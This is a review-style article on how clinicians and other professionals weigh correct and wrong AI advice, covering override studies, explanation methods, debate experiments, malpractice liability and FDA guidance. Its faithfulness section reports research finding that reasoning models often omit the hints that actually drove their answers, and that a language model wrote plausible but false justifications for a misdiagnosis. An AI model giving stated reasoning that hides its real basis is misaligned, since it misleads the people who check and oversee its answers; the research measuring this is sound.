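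Clinicians had a minute for each image, but the median assessment took three seconds, so they can't have thought long about most disagreements. More importantly, two ear specialists labelled the images independently, and the researchers discarded every image on which they disagreed. All the correct advice in the experiment therefore matched what two experts had already concluded unaided, so it was unfamiliar to the clinician who had made the mistake but not to the profession.

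### Barrett's oesophagus: advice that "did not feel right"

*Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence* had a firmer reference standard, because pathologists had confirmed every diagnosis from tissue samples. Its 22 endoscopists watched videos of Barrett's oesophagus and judged whether they showed cancerous or precancerous change. They disregarded correct AI advice in nearly 16% of all decisions, a total that includes the many in which the endoscopist and the AI agreed from the start.

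The results look much worse when the endoscopist and the AI disagreed. In 240 decisions, the endoscopist was wrong at first and the AI was right. The endoscopist switched to the correct answer in 86 of these (36%) and kept the wrong one in 154. In another 70 decisions, the endoscopist was right at first and the AI was wrong, and the endoscopist switched to the wrong answer in 20 (29%). Endoscopists accepted correct advice only slightly more often than wrong advice, and the difference could be due to chance.

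In interviews, endoscopists often could not explain why they had ignored the AI, except to say that its advice "did not feel right". The AI marked suspicious tissue with a coloured overlay, and one useful clue was whether the overlay stayed in place or flickered. Steady overlays accounted for 82% of the changes from a wrong answer to a right one, but only 37.5% of the changes from right to wrong.

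The researchers suggest that "blind trust" in the AI would have made around 16% more of the assessments correct. That figure omits 55 decisions in which the endoscopist was right and the AI was wrong. With those included, always following the AI would have raised accuracy by about 11 percentage points, from 74% to 85%.

### Changes of mind too small to alter a decision

Counts of accepted and rejected advice miss smaller changes of mind. A radiologist might go from 10% to 40% sure that an X-ray shows disease and still report it as normal. Agarwal, Moehring, Rajpurkar and Salz therefore studied how AI advice changed radiologists' probability estimates. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid, 2026) summarises their findings: radiologists gave the AI too little weight relative to their own first opinion. Agarwal and colleagues call this *automation neglect*.

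In simplified form, economists model such behaviour with the rule

new odds = old odds × *L*^*w*

where *L* is how many times likelier the AI's result is if the disease is present than if it is absent, and *w* is the weight the person gives it. A perfect reasoner has a *w* of 1. Suppose a radiologist puts the chance of disease at 20%, which is odds of 1 to 4, and *L* is 16. Full weight raises the odds to 4 to 1, or 80%. With a *w* of one half, the odds rise only to 1 to 1, or 50%. If the radiologist orders further tests above 60%, the underweighting changes the decision.

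Agarwal and colleagues' model fitted the radiologists' behavior best with the added assumption that radiologists treated the AI's result as independent of their own reading. But both readings may be based on the same shadow on the film, in which case the AI's agreement adds little. Radiologists can therefore give AI advice too little weight overall and still count some of the evidence twice.

It is unclear how widely this rule applies. Kovach and colleagues asked 377 US residents to judge from photographs whether people were over 21, and recorded their beliefs before and after AI advice, collecting 60,252 pairs. Participants changed their beliefs most when the AI contradicted a strong opinion, where the rule predicts small changes. But a large change in belief need not reverse a decision, since someone who is 95% sure can lose 30 percentage points of confidence and still reach the same conclusion.

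### Physicians and nurses who followed wrong advice

Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, gave 223 physicians enough evidence to discover that an AI was wrong. Each physician decided whether to give a drug to each of 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease, and learned after each decision whether the patient had recovered. The AI had labelled half of the patients as highly sensitive to the drug and half as having low sensitivity, but the labels were meaningless. In the first experiment, with 105 physicians, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it, whatever their label.

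They nevertheless treated 89% of the patients labelled highly sensitive and 56% of the others. Afterwards they rated the drug's effectiveness at 70 out of 100 for the first group and 51 for the second, when the correct rating was 50 for both. In the second experiment, with 118 physicians, 70% of patients recovered with or without the drug. Physicians still treated 78% of the patients labelled highly sensitive and 37% of the others, and rated the drug's effectiveness at 68 and 47 for the two groups.

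The labels also affected what physicians could learn, because someone who treats 89% of 30 patients leaves only about three untreated, too few to show how patients do without the drug. Vinas and colleagues acknowledge that some trust in the AI was reasonable, since the physicians knew nothing about the disease and had not been told whether the AI had been validated. Because the physicians had not first formed a judgment of their own, the experiments show how slowly people learn from outcomes that contradict an AI, rather than whether they give up a correct opinion.

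*Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* (Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses, 2026) tested 59 nurses and nine physicians. Each read 21 short cases with an AI diagnosis and recommendation. Ten of the recommendations were correct and 11 were deliberately wrong. Participants rejected 16% of the correct recommendations and accepted 50% of the wrong ones. These figures count 50 missing responses as rejections, and without them the shares are 13% and 52%. On average, participants trusted the wrong recommendations less than the correct ones, by about 0.8 points on a seven-point scale.

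The AI in the study was wrong more than half the time, and few hospitals would keep such a system. The study also did not record what participants would have decided alone, and it let them only accept or reject the advice. Choudhury and colleagues cite research in intensive care units by Sivaraman and colleagues, in which clinicians often followed part of the AI's treatment advice, rejected another part, or delayed acting on it.

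### Why the results differ

Choudhury and colleagues contrast their results with a 2025 study by Küper and colleagues, in which 223 dermatologists relied more on correct advice than on wrong advice but mostly relied on their own judgment. The dermatologists classified images in their own specialty, whereas most participants in the vignette study were nurses assessing diagnoses across general medicine.

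Three of the experiments allow a rough comparison of how well people told correct advice from wrong advice:

| Experiment | Cases counted | Correct advice accepted | Wrong advice accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yi and colleagues, ear images | Disagreements | about 85% | about 30% |
| *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence* | Disagreements | 36% | 29% |
| Choudhury and colleagues, vignettes | All | 84% | 50% |

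Expertise explains part of the pattern. The ear professors resisted both correct and wrong advice more than the residents did, and the dermatologists' self-reliance fits with this. But false mammogram suggestions misled even very experienced radiologists in the study by Dratsch and colleagues, and the physicians in the drug experiments averaged more than ten years in practice.

How easily people can see the AI's error seems at least as important. In the drug experiments, participants could not detect the error from any single patient, because the labels were wrong only on average. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* describes a series of experiments in which participants classified images by their mix of dark and light cells, so they could check the advice by looking. On near-even images that the AI misclassified, participants who knew nothing about its accuracy made errors 29% of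 the time. The rate was 20% among those told that the AI was right 80% of the time, and 13% among those told that it was wrong 20% of the time, although the two statements mean the same thing. The warning did not seem to make people worse at using correct advice.

To accept correct advice they disagree with, professionals have to be able to see their own error. An ear doctor who has overlooked fluid behind the eardrum may recognise it once the AI names it, but early change in Barrett's oesophagus may still look like harmless tissue on a second viewing. This would explain why acceptance of correct advice differed so much between the two experiments. However, the ear AI was also more accurate, and no experiment has separately varied expertise, task and how visible the error is.

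### An AI that sometimes stays silent

If experts discount advice partly because checking it is tiring, giving them less of it might help. Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026) tested this in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* with 455 people recruited online, who each made eight personal finance decisions. Each decision had two good options and two or three poor ones. About half of the participants received AI advice on every decision. The rest were told that the AI would advise only when its input was likely to help, and it withheld advice on two randomly chosen decisions. On the last two decisions, the AI gave both groups advice, recommending a good option other than the participant's first choice.

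Among the participants who rated their own financial skill highest, about a quarter of the total, 53.3% accepted this final advice if their adviser had sometimes abstained, compared with 38.2% if it had always given advice. Among everyone else, acceptance was slightly lower with the adviser that sometimes abstained (68.1%, compared with 73.4%), but this difference could be chance. The effect of abstention varied with participants' belief in their own expertise but not with their actual accuracy on the questions.

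Abstention seems to have prevented a decline in how often self-perceived experts accepted correct advice. When their initial answer was poor, those with the constant adviser accepted 57% of its corrections early on and 41% later, even though all of its advice was sound. Those with the abstaining adviser accepted 61% early on and 67% later, and they also found the task less mentally demanding. Wolczynski and colleagues attribute the higher acceptance to this lower demand, but they estimate that it accounts for only about two percentage points of the 15-point difference.

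When one AI abstained, the always-advising AI recommended the alternative good option, even to people who had already chosen well. These needless contradictions could have annoyed the experts. Wolczynski and colleagues found no sign that experts who were contradicted more often accepted less advice later, but they did not test an always-advising AI that confirmed good answers. It is also unclear how the result would apply to professionals. A real system would have to determine when to abstain, and if it did so whenever a case was unusual, it would withhold some of the unfamiliar advice that professionals most need.

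### Overrides in working clinics

There is less evidence from working clinics, and it is mostly self-reported. *Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology* surveyed 65 radiologists who read scans remotely with an AI that flags bleeding in the brain. Of these, 33 trusted the AI when it agreed with their own reading, but only two trusted it when it conflicted with their first impression.

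False alarms are a likely reason. Only 12 of the 65 thought they were rare enough to be acceptable, and 22 thought the time spent on them outweighed the system's benefits. If most conflicts are false alarms, it is sensible to distrust the AI in a conflict, as the earlier calculation for a rare disease showed. However, the survey measured attitudes rather than behavior, and the vignette study showed that people also accept advice they do not much trust.

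Some professionals stop consulting the system. Wolczynski and colleagues describe a field study by Lebovitz and colleagues in which radiologists in two of three departments found that reconciling the AI's advice with their own views took so much work that they left it out of their final judgments. Nobody can count overrides in such departments, because the radiologists no longer consider the advice.

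*Why Do Decision Makers (Not) Use AI?* (Yu, Talwalkar and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with 16 practitioners and researchers in medicine, law, journalism and the public sector. A participant from the legal field compared risk scores for reoffending with expert testimony. A defence lawyer can cross-examine an expert about the reasons for a prediction, but cannot question a score. A public-sector participant said an algorithm's mistake is harder to explain afterwards than a human one. Both concerns give professionals a reason to prefer a conclusion they can defend themselves.

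### Liability for disagreeing with the AI

A doctor who overrides an AI may have to defend the decision in court. Michael Bernstein and colleagues tested how jurors might react in an experiment published in *NEJM AI*. More than 1,300 members of the public read about a radiologist who was being sued for missing a brain bleed or a lung cancer. The researchers varied whether the radiologist had used an AI, whether the AI had found the problem, and whether participants knew its error rate.

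When the AI had caught what the radiologist missed, participants sided with the patient 72.9% of the time in the brain-bleed case and 78.7% in the cancer case, according to *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026). For the brain bleed, *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (Brown University, 2025) reports that participants sided with the patient just over 56% of the time when no AI was used and 50% when the AI had also missed the bleed. Disregarding the AI's correct finding therefore hurt the radiologist's defence, while agreement from the AI did little to help it. 2 Minute Medicine describes the results for no AI and an agreeing AI as equivalent.

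Participants judged the radiologist less harshly when they knew the AI's error rates. Some were told its *false omission rate*, the share of its all-clear results that are wrong. When the AI and the radiologist had both missed the bleed, this information reduced the share of participants who sided with the patient from a half to a third. Participants were also more lenient towards a radiologist who had contradicted the AI if they knew its *false discovery rate*, the share of its flags that are false alarms.

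The participants were laypeople reading short summaries, so the percentages do not predict real verdicts, and Bettelheim notes that there are few legal precedents. The experiment also did not test whether fear of a lawsuit changes what radiologists do. But radiologists have a legal incentive to follow up every flag, even one that is probably wrong. They will rarely be sued for correctly dismissing a false alarm, so courts mostly hear about overrides that went wrong. Bernstein worries about this kind of "defensive medicine", which adds cost and makes patients anxious. In breast screening, where most flags are false positives, it could mean recalling many healthy women.

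Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, note that experiments in the United States suggest lay jurors are more likely to hold physicians liable for rejecting an AI's recommendation. Liability may therefore encourage doctors to follow unfamiliar advice, even though it departs from standard care. In November 2026 the American Medical Association called for laws to shield clinicians from liability when AI products harm patients.

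How the radiologist uses the AI also affects blame. Penn State's *How AI integrated clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* describes a second mock-jury experiment, in which the AI flagged a brain bleed and the radiologist wrongly judged the scan normal. The radiologist read the scan either only after seeing the flag or both before and after. Radiology Business' *Medical malpractice and AI* reports that 75% of participants found the radiologist at fault after the single reading and 53% after the double one. Reading the scan first is a precaution researchers also use to separate copying from independent judgment, and it may help a doctor catch the AI's errors. Here it only made the radiologist look more careful, because the radiologist missed the bleed in both versions.

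## Whether explanations and counter-arguments help people check advice

To help professionals see their own mistakes, developers attach explanations to AI advice, and some researchers have a second AI argue against the advice. An explanation can make people follow advice more often without helping them tell right advice from wrong, so a good experiment has to measure both effects.

### How the main kinds of explanation work

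*Feature attribution* divides a model's output among its inputs. One common method uses *Shapley values*, which come from game theory, where they divide the proceeds of joint work among the people who did it. Suppose a lender refuses anyone who scores below 620. One applicant has high debt and a recent missed payment, and the model gives these scores to otherwise identical people:

| | No missed payment | Missed payment |
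|---|---|---|
| Normal debt | 700 | 670 |
| High debt | 660 | 590 |

The applicant's 590 is 110 points below the 700 of someone with neither problem. To divide up those points, the method starts at 700, adds the two problems one at a time in each possible order, and averages the drop that each one causes:

- High debt costs 40 points when it comes first and 80 when it comes second, an average of 60.
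- The missed payment costs 30 points when it comes first and 70 when it comes second, an average of 50.

Three inputs have six possible orders and 20 inputs have more than two quintillion, so software usually estimates the averages. A loan officer can use the result to check whether the model relied on something improper or on somebody else's missed payment, but not whether people with this much debt default more often. The shares also depend on the starting point. Compared with someone who has high debt but no missed payment and scores 660, the applicant has lost 70 points, all from the missed payment.

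A *counterfactual* explanation describes a change that would have altered the decision, such as "approved if debt were lower". Software finds one by searching for a small change to the inputs that moves the result across the threshold. This applicant would get the loan with normal debt (a score of 670) or without the missed payment (660). Both explanations are true, so the lender has to choose which to give. Applicants can use counterfactuals to see what they could do differently, and experts can use them to test whether the model reacts sensibly to changes. However, counterfactuals describe the model's behaviour, not the applicant's real risk.

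A *heat map* colours the parts of an image that most influenced the model. Grad-CAM, a popular method, takes the patterns detected by a late layer of the network, weights each by how strongly it affects the predicted diagnosis, adds them together, and overlays the result on the image. A dermatologist can then see whether the model responded to a mole or to the ruler beside it. The map does not show why that area affected the prediction. The Norwegian radiologists gained little from being told where to look.

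Other systems retrieve *similar past cases* with known diagnoses for a doctor to compare with the new patient, so it matters a great deal which cases they select. In *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) showed doctors only images that shared the predicted diagnosis. A doctor could see that a rash resembled other cases of Lyme disease, but not whether it resembled another condition more closely. Cabitza (2024) gave 16 orthopaedists similar X-rays for each possible answer and no recommendation. The orthopaedists became more confident, but not notably more accurate.

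Language models can also give *written reasons*, either by reasoning step by step before they answer or by justifying the answer afterwards. A reader who knows the field can check each step. *Quotations from sources* are easier to check, because the reader only has to find the passage and decide whether it supports the claim. But the reader can't tell from a quotation what the AI left out, such as a later email that withdraws the quoted one.

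### Testing whether an explanation matches the model

An explanation is *faithful* if it reports what the model actually used to reach its answer. Researchers have several ways to test this.

The simplest test is to change the inputs that the explanation cites. If high debt caused a refusal, giving the model a normal debt figure should change the score more than changing an input the explanation did not mention. The test can mislead when several causes overlap. If the lender's cut-off were 680, the applicant above would still be refused if only one problem were corrected, and a tester who looked only at the decision might conclude that neither mattered. Blanking out part of an image causes a different difficulty, because the model may react to the blank patch itself.

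A second test replaces the model's learned weights with random numbers. A randomised model contains no information about disease, so its heat maps should look different from those of the trained model. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo and colleagues found that Grad-CAM's maps changed as they should, but some widely used methods produced much the same map either way, and those maps mostly traced the edges in the picture.

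To test whether a language model's stated reasoning is faithful, researchers ask it a question, then ask again with a hint that points to a particular answer, such as a remark that a professor favours it. If the model switches to that answer, the hint probably caused the switch, and faithful reasoning should mention it. Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints it had used 25% of the time on average, and DeepSeek R1 39%. Newer models have replaced both, so the exact rates are out of date. But a model that omits its real reason can still write a fluent and plausible argument, so fluency is poor evidence of faithfulness.

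In some medical experiments, the written reasons could not have reflected how the AI reached its diagnosis. In the dermatology study, one model made the diagnosis and a language model, GPT-4V, wrote the reasons. When the first model misclassified a harmless mole as melanoma, GPT-4V described the mole as though it met the criteria for melanoma.

Faithfulness matters most to someone checking the system. A faithful heat map that highlights the ruler exposes a fault that will affect many patients. Someone deciding a single case may not need a faithful explanation, since a quoted contract clause settles a question however the AI found it. Fok and Weld's argument that explanations should make an answer verifiable is about deciding single cases. A faithful explanation may also be useless to the person deciding, because it can accurately show that the model relied on a texture no radiologist can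 interpret.

### Experiments with clinicians

Almost every kind of explanation changes how much weight clinicians give AI advice but does not necessarily help them tell correct advice from incorrect, according to the summary of clinical research in *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026).

The largest recent gain from an explanation was in radiology. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, gave 101 US radiologists 20 real cases each, with a short history and at least one scan. One group worked alone, and the others received advice from GPT-4 in one of three formats: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a ranked list of five diagnoses with a short justification for each, or one diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. Radiologists who saw the step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage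 points more accurate than those working alone and 7.2 points more accurate than those given little or no explanation. The other two formats did not significantly improve accuracy over working alone.

Part of the reason is that the AI was more accurate when it reasoned step by step, getting 16 of the 20 cases right, compared with 15 when it gave only a diagnosis and 13 when it ranked five diagnoses and only the first counted. Spitzer and colleagues tried to correct for this in two ways. Step-by-step reasoning still had an advantage in a statistical model that adjusted for whether the AI was correct. But when they kept only the cases where the AI was equally right or wrong in every format, the advantage was no longer significant, and radiologists who saw the ranked list did about as well (95.8% correct, compared with 94.0%). This second correction also removed the cases where the AI's help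 may have mattered most.

Spitzer and colleagues believe that the reasoning helped radiologists to spot the AI's errors. Their own figures give only partial support:

| How often radiologists gave the AI's diagnosis | Bare diagnosis | Ranked list (first choice) | Step by step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis right, explanation right | 90.1% | 87.7% | 90.8% |
| Diagnosis right, explanation wrong | 81.2% | 75.0% | 94.0% |
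| Diagnosis wrong, explanation wrong | 30.6% | 80.0% | 30.4% |

GPT-4 alone was more accurate than any of the groups. Radiologists repeated the AI's wrong diagnoses about as often with step-by-step reasoning as without it. They also gave the right diagnosis slightly more often when the reasoning contained an error than when it was sound, which is hard to explain if they were checking each step. These comparisons are rough because the AI got different cases wrong in different formats and the radiologists recorded no diagnosis before seeing the advice. The clearest result is that people who saw a ranked list often adopted its first entry even when it was wrong.

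Explanations in a specialist's own vocabulary seem to help a little. Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues (2025), in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, trained a system to detect, name and mark the features that dermatologists use to tell melanomas from harmless moles. Seventy-six dermatologists diagnosed 16 images with the AI's prediction alone, and then the same images with the explanation added. Their average accuracy rose from 79.9% to 82.7%; 34 improved, 20 got worse and 22 did not change. Because the explained version always came second, familiarity with the images may account for some of the gain.

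An earlier experiment with this kind of system found less benefit from explanations. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (2024), the AI's prediction raised clinicians' accuracy from 66.2% to 72.3%, and explanations added no significant further improvement. Replying to a critique by Rosenbacke and colleagues, the research team later reported on 359 cases in which a correct AI had contradicted the clinician. The clinician's final answer was wrong in 170 of these cases when the AI gave only a prediction and in 160 when it also gave an explanation, a difference of ten. The explanations may have been of little use because they named features that clinicians had presumably already looked for and not seen.

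The same breakdown shows that the best-performing clinicians made 26 errors without AI and 38 with it. Some of that increase is to be expected, because people selected for an unusually good first score tend to do a little worse the second time, with or without AI.

#### When written reasons helped least

Xu and colleagues compared four formats for AI advice with 153 primary care physicians, who each typed in diagnoses for 12 photographs of skin conditions. Some saw only the AI's prediction and its confidence, while others also saw a heat map, similar images or written reasons. The prediction alone raised the share of correct first-choice diagnoses by about 26 percentage points. Adding written reasons to the prediction raised it by about 18, although the difference between the two formats could be due to chance.

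Wrong advice did little to lower these physicians' accuracy, which Xu and colleagues attribute to the physicians' expertise. That is plausible, because medical students who did the same task followed the AI more, whether it was right or wrong. But without help, the physicians named the correct disease first only 11.5% of the time, so there were very few correct answers that wrong advice could change.

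Written reasons improved the physicians' sense of when they were right. The correlation between their confidence and accuracy was 0.08 without AI and 0.49 with written reasons. But physicians deferred more to the AI when they saw its advice first, and this effect was largest when the advice came with written reasons. In that case, the share of physicians who were right only when the AI was right rose by 19 percentage points.

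The study also tested how well 623 members of the public could tell melanomas from harmless moles. Correct advice raised their accuracy by 13.4 percentage points with written reasons and 8.6 without any explanation. Wrong advice lowered it by 21.1 points with written reasons and 14.6 without any explanation. Written reasons strengthened the effect of both correct and wrong advice, and correct advice still helped when dermatologists rated the reasons as poor.

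#### Conflicting evidence on format and experience

Evidence on which format works best is scattered. Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026), in *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful*, found 51 studies in which clinicians had evaluated explanations of AI that reads medical images. In several, explanations that used similar cases or medical concepts were associated with both better decisions and more favourable opinions. Heat maps and other attributions improved clinicians' opinions more clearly than their decisions. But *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025) describes an experiment in which radiologists did better with explanations that pointed to features of the individual image than with comparisons to typical examples.

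Many studies also judge explanations by how often people agree with the AI, but higher agreement is an improvement only if the extra agreement is with correct advice. In *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* (2024), for example, participants agreed with the AI 76% of the time when it showed similar cases and 63% of the time when it showed how much each symptom contributed to its advice.

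In *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems*, Rezaeian, Bayrak and Asan (2025) tested confidence scores, a very brief form of explanation, in an online experiment on breast cancer decisions with 28 health professionals. They found that high scores increased trust but also caused over-reliance and reduced diagnostic accuracy.

Experiments outside medicine show a similar pattern. Participants in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) answered 37.0% of questions correctly on their own, 49.8% after seeing the AI's answer and 48.8% after also reading its explanation, while their confidence rose. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised the share of appropriate decisions by two to four percentage points but had no measurable effect on how often people overrode wrong advice (40.0% without explanations, 37.7% with them).

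Showing people evidence without a verdict may help them check advice better. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), people judged whether AI-written sentences were accurate, with help from an AI fact-checker. They relied on it too much when it showed its verdict, explanation and confidence score, and trusted it more appropriately when it showed only search results and evidence. This is consistent with the case for showing quotations, since the reader has to decide what the evidence means.

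### Counter-arguments and debate

A single explanation normally supports the AI's own answer. Researchers test the risk of this with a set-up called *consultancy*, in which one AI argues for a randomly chosen answer and so is right half the time. *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes experiments by Khan and colleagues in which judges agreed more often with a more capable consultant. That consultant was no more likely to be right, so the judges became less accurate. The result shows that a better argument is not in itself a sign of a better answer, although a real adviser is usually right far more than half the time.

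A debate also gives the judge the case against a claim. Carro and colleagues tested this in experiments with 507 people in total, using claims about little-known scientific developments. They arranged for about half the judges to start with a mistaken general belief, for example that supersonic airliners never existed. Each judge chose between two specific statements, read a debate in which two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 took three short turns each, and chose again. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. With a single consultant instead of a debate, it went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a difference that could be due to chance.

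This result is encouraging for unfamiliar advice, because the judges had to give up something they believed. But the improvement was modest, since debate took them from worse than chance (50%) to somewhat better. The judges in the consultancy experiment also started about ten points higher, so they had fewer errors to correct.

Carro and colleagues also compared ways of combining several judges. Voting weighted by the judges raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%, the best result for human judges. In panels of similar AI judges that discussed the question, outnumbered members who were right gave up their answer more often than outnumbered members who were wrong adopted the correct one. Diverse panels showed the reverse. A hospital or law firm that sends disputed advice to a panel might therefore collect written votes before any discussion, to record the view of a lone expert who recognises an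 unfamiliar recommendation as correct.

Earlier research suggests that debate helps mainly when the debaters have information the judge lacks. According to Carro and colleagues' summary, debate beat a single adviser when the debaters could read a text hidden from the judge. When the judge had the same information as the debaters, debate did not consistently beat letting the judge answer directly. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), debate outperformed a single adviser for all five types of judge, and the human judges were right 70.1% of the time.

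These judges were mostly laypeople, and there is much less evidence from professionals. In *From Oracular to Judicial*, Cabitza, Famiglini and colleagues (2025) gave clinicians two contrasting explanations to weigh. Experienced users became more accurate on complex cases, though the improvement was barely statistically significant (p = 0.045). Less experienced users benefited less, possibly because the comparison was too demanding. Gaube and colleagues (2023), by contrast, found that ordinary explanations helped the least experienced clinicians most. The two findings are compatible if novices need the information in an explanation, while experts already have it and need a reason to reconsider.

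Fregosi, Natali and Cabitza (2025), in *Judicial Protocols in Diagnostic AI*, describe a more direct test. Medical students and clinicians diagnose five cases, each with one explained recommendation, then five more in which either one system presents two rival diagnoses or two systems each give arguments for a different diagnosis. The fixed order is a weakness because participants may improve with practice. Fregosi and colleagues were still collecting data when they described the design.

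### The FDA's rule on independent review

US regulators rely on the idea that clinicians can check advice if they can see its basis. Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, software that advises clinicians is exempt from regulation as a medical device if it meets four criteria. It must not analyse medical images, or signals such as heart traces. It must work with medical information, and it must support or make recommendations to a health professional. Criterion 4 requires the developer to intend that the professional can independently review the basis of each recommendation, so that they do not rely primarily on the recommendation itself. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), which is non-binding guidance, gives the agency's current interpretation of these criteria.

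For criterion 4, FDA (2026) recommends that developers describe in plain language what the software is for, which inputs it needs, how they built it and how it performed in clinical studies. The output should also tell the clinician about missing or unexpected data for the individual patient. Much of this information concerns the system's record, but it does not include how often the software is right when the clinician disagrees with its recommendation.

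#### What changed in January 2026

The FDA revised the guidance on 6 January 2026 and reissued it on 29 January. The 2022 version had treated software that gave one specific recommendation as a device, which pushed developers to offer lists of options. The FDA still interprets the law that way, but it no longer intends to enforce device requirements if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. One example is software that recommends a particular antibiotic based on symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier antibiotic use. The law firm Covington points out that the FDA has not explained how developers should decide that only one option is appropriate.

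The FDA also moved its restriction on urgent decisions from criterion 3 to criterion 4, reasoning that a clinician in a hurry is unlikely to have time to review the basis of the advice. For example, software that predicts a heart attack or stroke over the longer term may escape enforcement, but software that predicts one in the next 24 hours does not. Covington considers the practical effect unchanged and notes that the FDA still has not defined "time-critical".

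The FDA's new guidance gives developers somewhat more freedom in how they describe their software. According to National Law Review's *Ringing in the New Year with Digital Health* (2026), the FDA previously recommended describing the algorithm's logic, but this now appears to be one acceptable way to explain the general approach. The new guidance also warns against overloading clinicians with information.

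#### Whether the experiments support it

Two experiments count against the old preference for lists. In the radiology trial, people shown a ranked list often adopted its first entry when it was wrong. In the second experiment, reported in *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) asked 228 US critical care physicians to choose fluids and blood-pressure drugs for up to six difficult sepsis patients. Five sepsis experts had rated every possible treatment in advance.

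| What the physicians saw | Optimal choices | Optimal choices if they had always followed the AI |
|---|---|---|
| No advice | 47.1% | |
| One recommended treatment | 56.3% | 31.8% |
| Two or three options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| One to three options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |

No format was significantly better than no advice, though the single recommendation came close and was significantly better than showing options to avoid. The physicians did much better than the poor advice they received. They rarely moved from a good single recommendation to a neighbouring treatment, meaning one slightly different in fluids or drugs, but did so more often when the recommendation was poor. In those cases, neighbouring choices were far more likely to be optimal than choices further away. Several physicians wrote that the advice had made them think harder about the patient. Some who saw several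 options found them confusing, and one called it "frustrating to get opposing recommendations with similar confidence".

The physicians took a median of 106 seconds per case, so a quick decision can still include useful scrutiny, at least for written cases with no deteriorating patient in the room. But the scores measure agreement with an expert panel, so a correct but unfamiliar choice could score lower.

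The evidence for the FDA's broader assumption is weak, because explanations increase confidence and compliance more reliably than they help clinicians catch errors or recognise correct advice. The FDA's concern about automation bias has better support than the evidence it cites. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* criticises the agency for relying on one 2004 article from an aerospace institute, but newer experiments also find that people follow wrong advice. None of these experiments tests the FDA's rule directly. Most involve images, which criterion 1 excludes from the exemption, and those on sepsis involve decisions that are often too urgent to meet criterion 4.

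Criterion 4 concerns what the developer intends and discloses. The FDA says only that some developers may need usability testing to see whether they meet it. A more demanding test would give clinicians both right and wrong recommendations that contradict their first judgment, and measure how often they can tell which are right.

The exemption also suits familiar advice best. The FDA expects recommendations to rest on "well-understood and accepted sources", such as clinical guidelines and peer-reviewed studies. If software that predicts heart disease also uses genetic variants with no established relevance, the FDA treats it as a device. Software that bases its advice on a pattern medicine does not yet recognise will therefore usually need regulatory review, whatever explanation comes with the advice.

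### Reasons for refusing credit

In the US, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, entitle a refused applicant to the specific principal reasons for a lender's decision. The explanation must be faithful, meaning that it gives the reasons the lender actually used. Saying that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score is not enough. The official commentary on the rule advises that giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help.

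Complex models make the reasons for a refusal harder to extract. FinRegLab, a US research organisation, worked with Stanford researchers to evaluate commercial and open-source explanation tools on lending models in *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness* (2022). Some tools reliably identified the inputs behind refusals, even in complex models, but no tool was best for every purpose.

Even with a faithful tool, the lender must choose how to select reasons. The commentary allows several methods, including comparing the applicant with all applicants or with those who only just qualified. As in the earlier example, a different comparison can change which problem looks most important, so two honest lenders using the same model could give the same applicant different main reasons. An applicant can use these reasons to correct a false record of a missed payment, but neither the applicant nor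 an underwriter reviewing the file can tell from them whether the model estimated the lending risk correctly. Checking that requires repayment records, which do not exist for people the lender turned away.

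## Cases in which experts learned a feature that a model had found

An explanation of a single recommendation rarely gives experts knowledge that their whole profession lacks. A slower approach is to identify a feature that a model has learned from thousands of past cases, teach experts to recognize it, and test whether it still predicts outcomes when they look for it themselves. If it does, they can use it to check later recommendations. Researchers have taken this approach furthest in colorectal cancer.

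### Tumour cells next to fat

After surgeons remove a bowel tumour, a pathologist examines thin slices of it under a microscope. The findings help doctors decide whether to give chemotherapy, which is difficult in stage II disease because the drugs help only a small share of patients. *Interpretable survival prediction for colorectal cancer using deep learning* (Wulczyn, Steiner and colleagues, 2021) describes a model developed on 3,652 stage II and III cases from Graz, Austria. One network located the tumour on each slide. A second learned to predict survival from small image patches of that area, with no features specified in advance.

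The team then tested the model on 1,239 other cases from the same period and 738 later ones. Given one patient who died of the cancer within five years and one who did not, the model assigned the higher risk to the patient who died about 70% of the time. Among the stage II patients in the later set, 57% of the high-risk group and 86% of the low-risk group survived the disease for five years.

Wulczyn and colleagues tested whether the model had simply rediscovered what pathologists already record by trying to predict its scores from known features, such as age, the depth of the tumour and its spread to lymph nodes. These features explained only 18% of the variance in scores between patients. The scores therefore do not merely reproduce standard staging, but they could still reflect known warning signs that were missing from the data, such as tumour budding, in which small clusters of cells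 break away at the tumour's edge.

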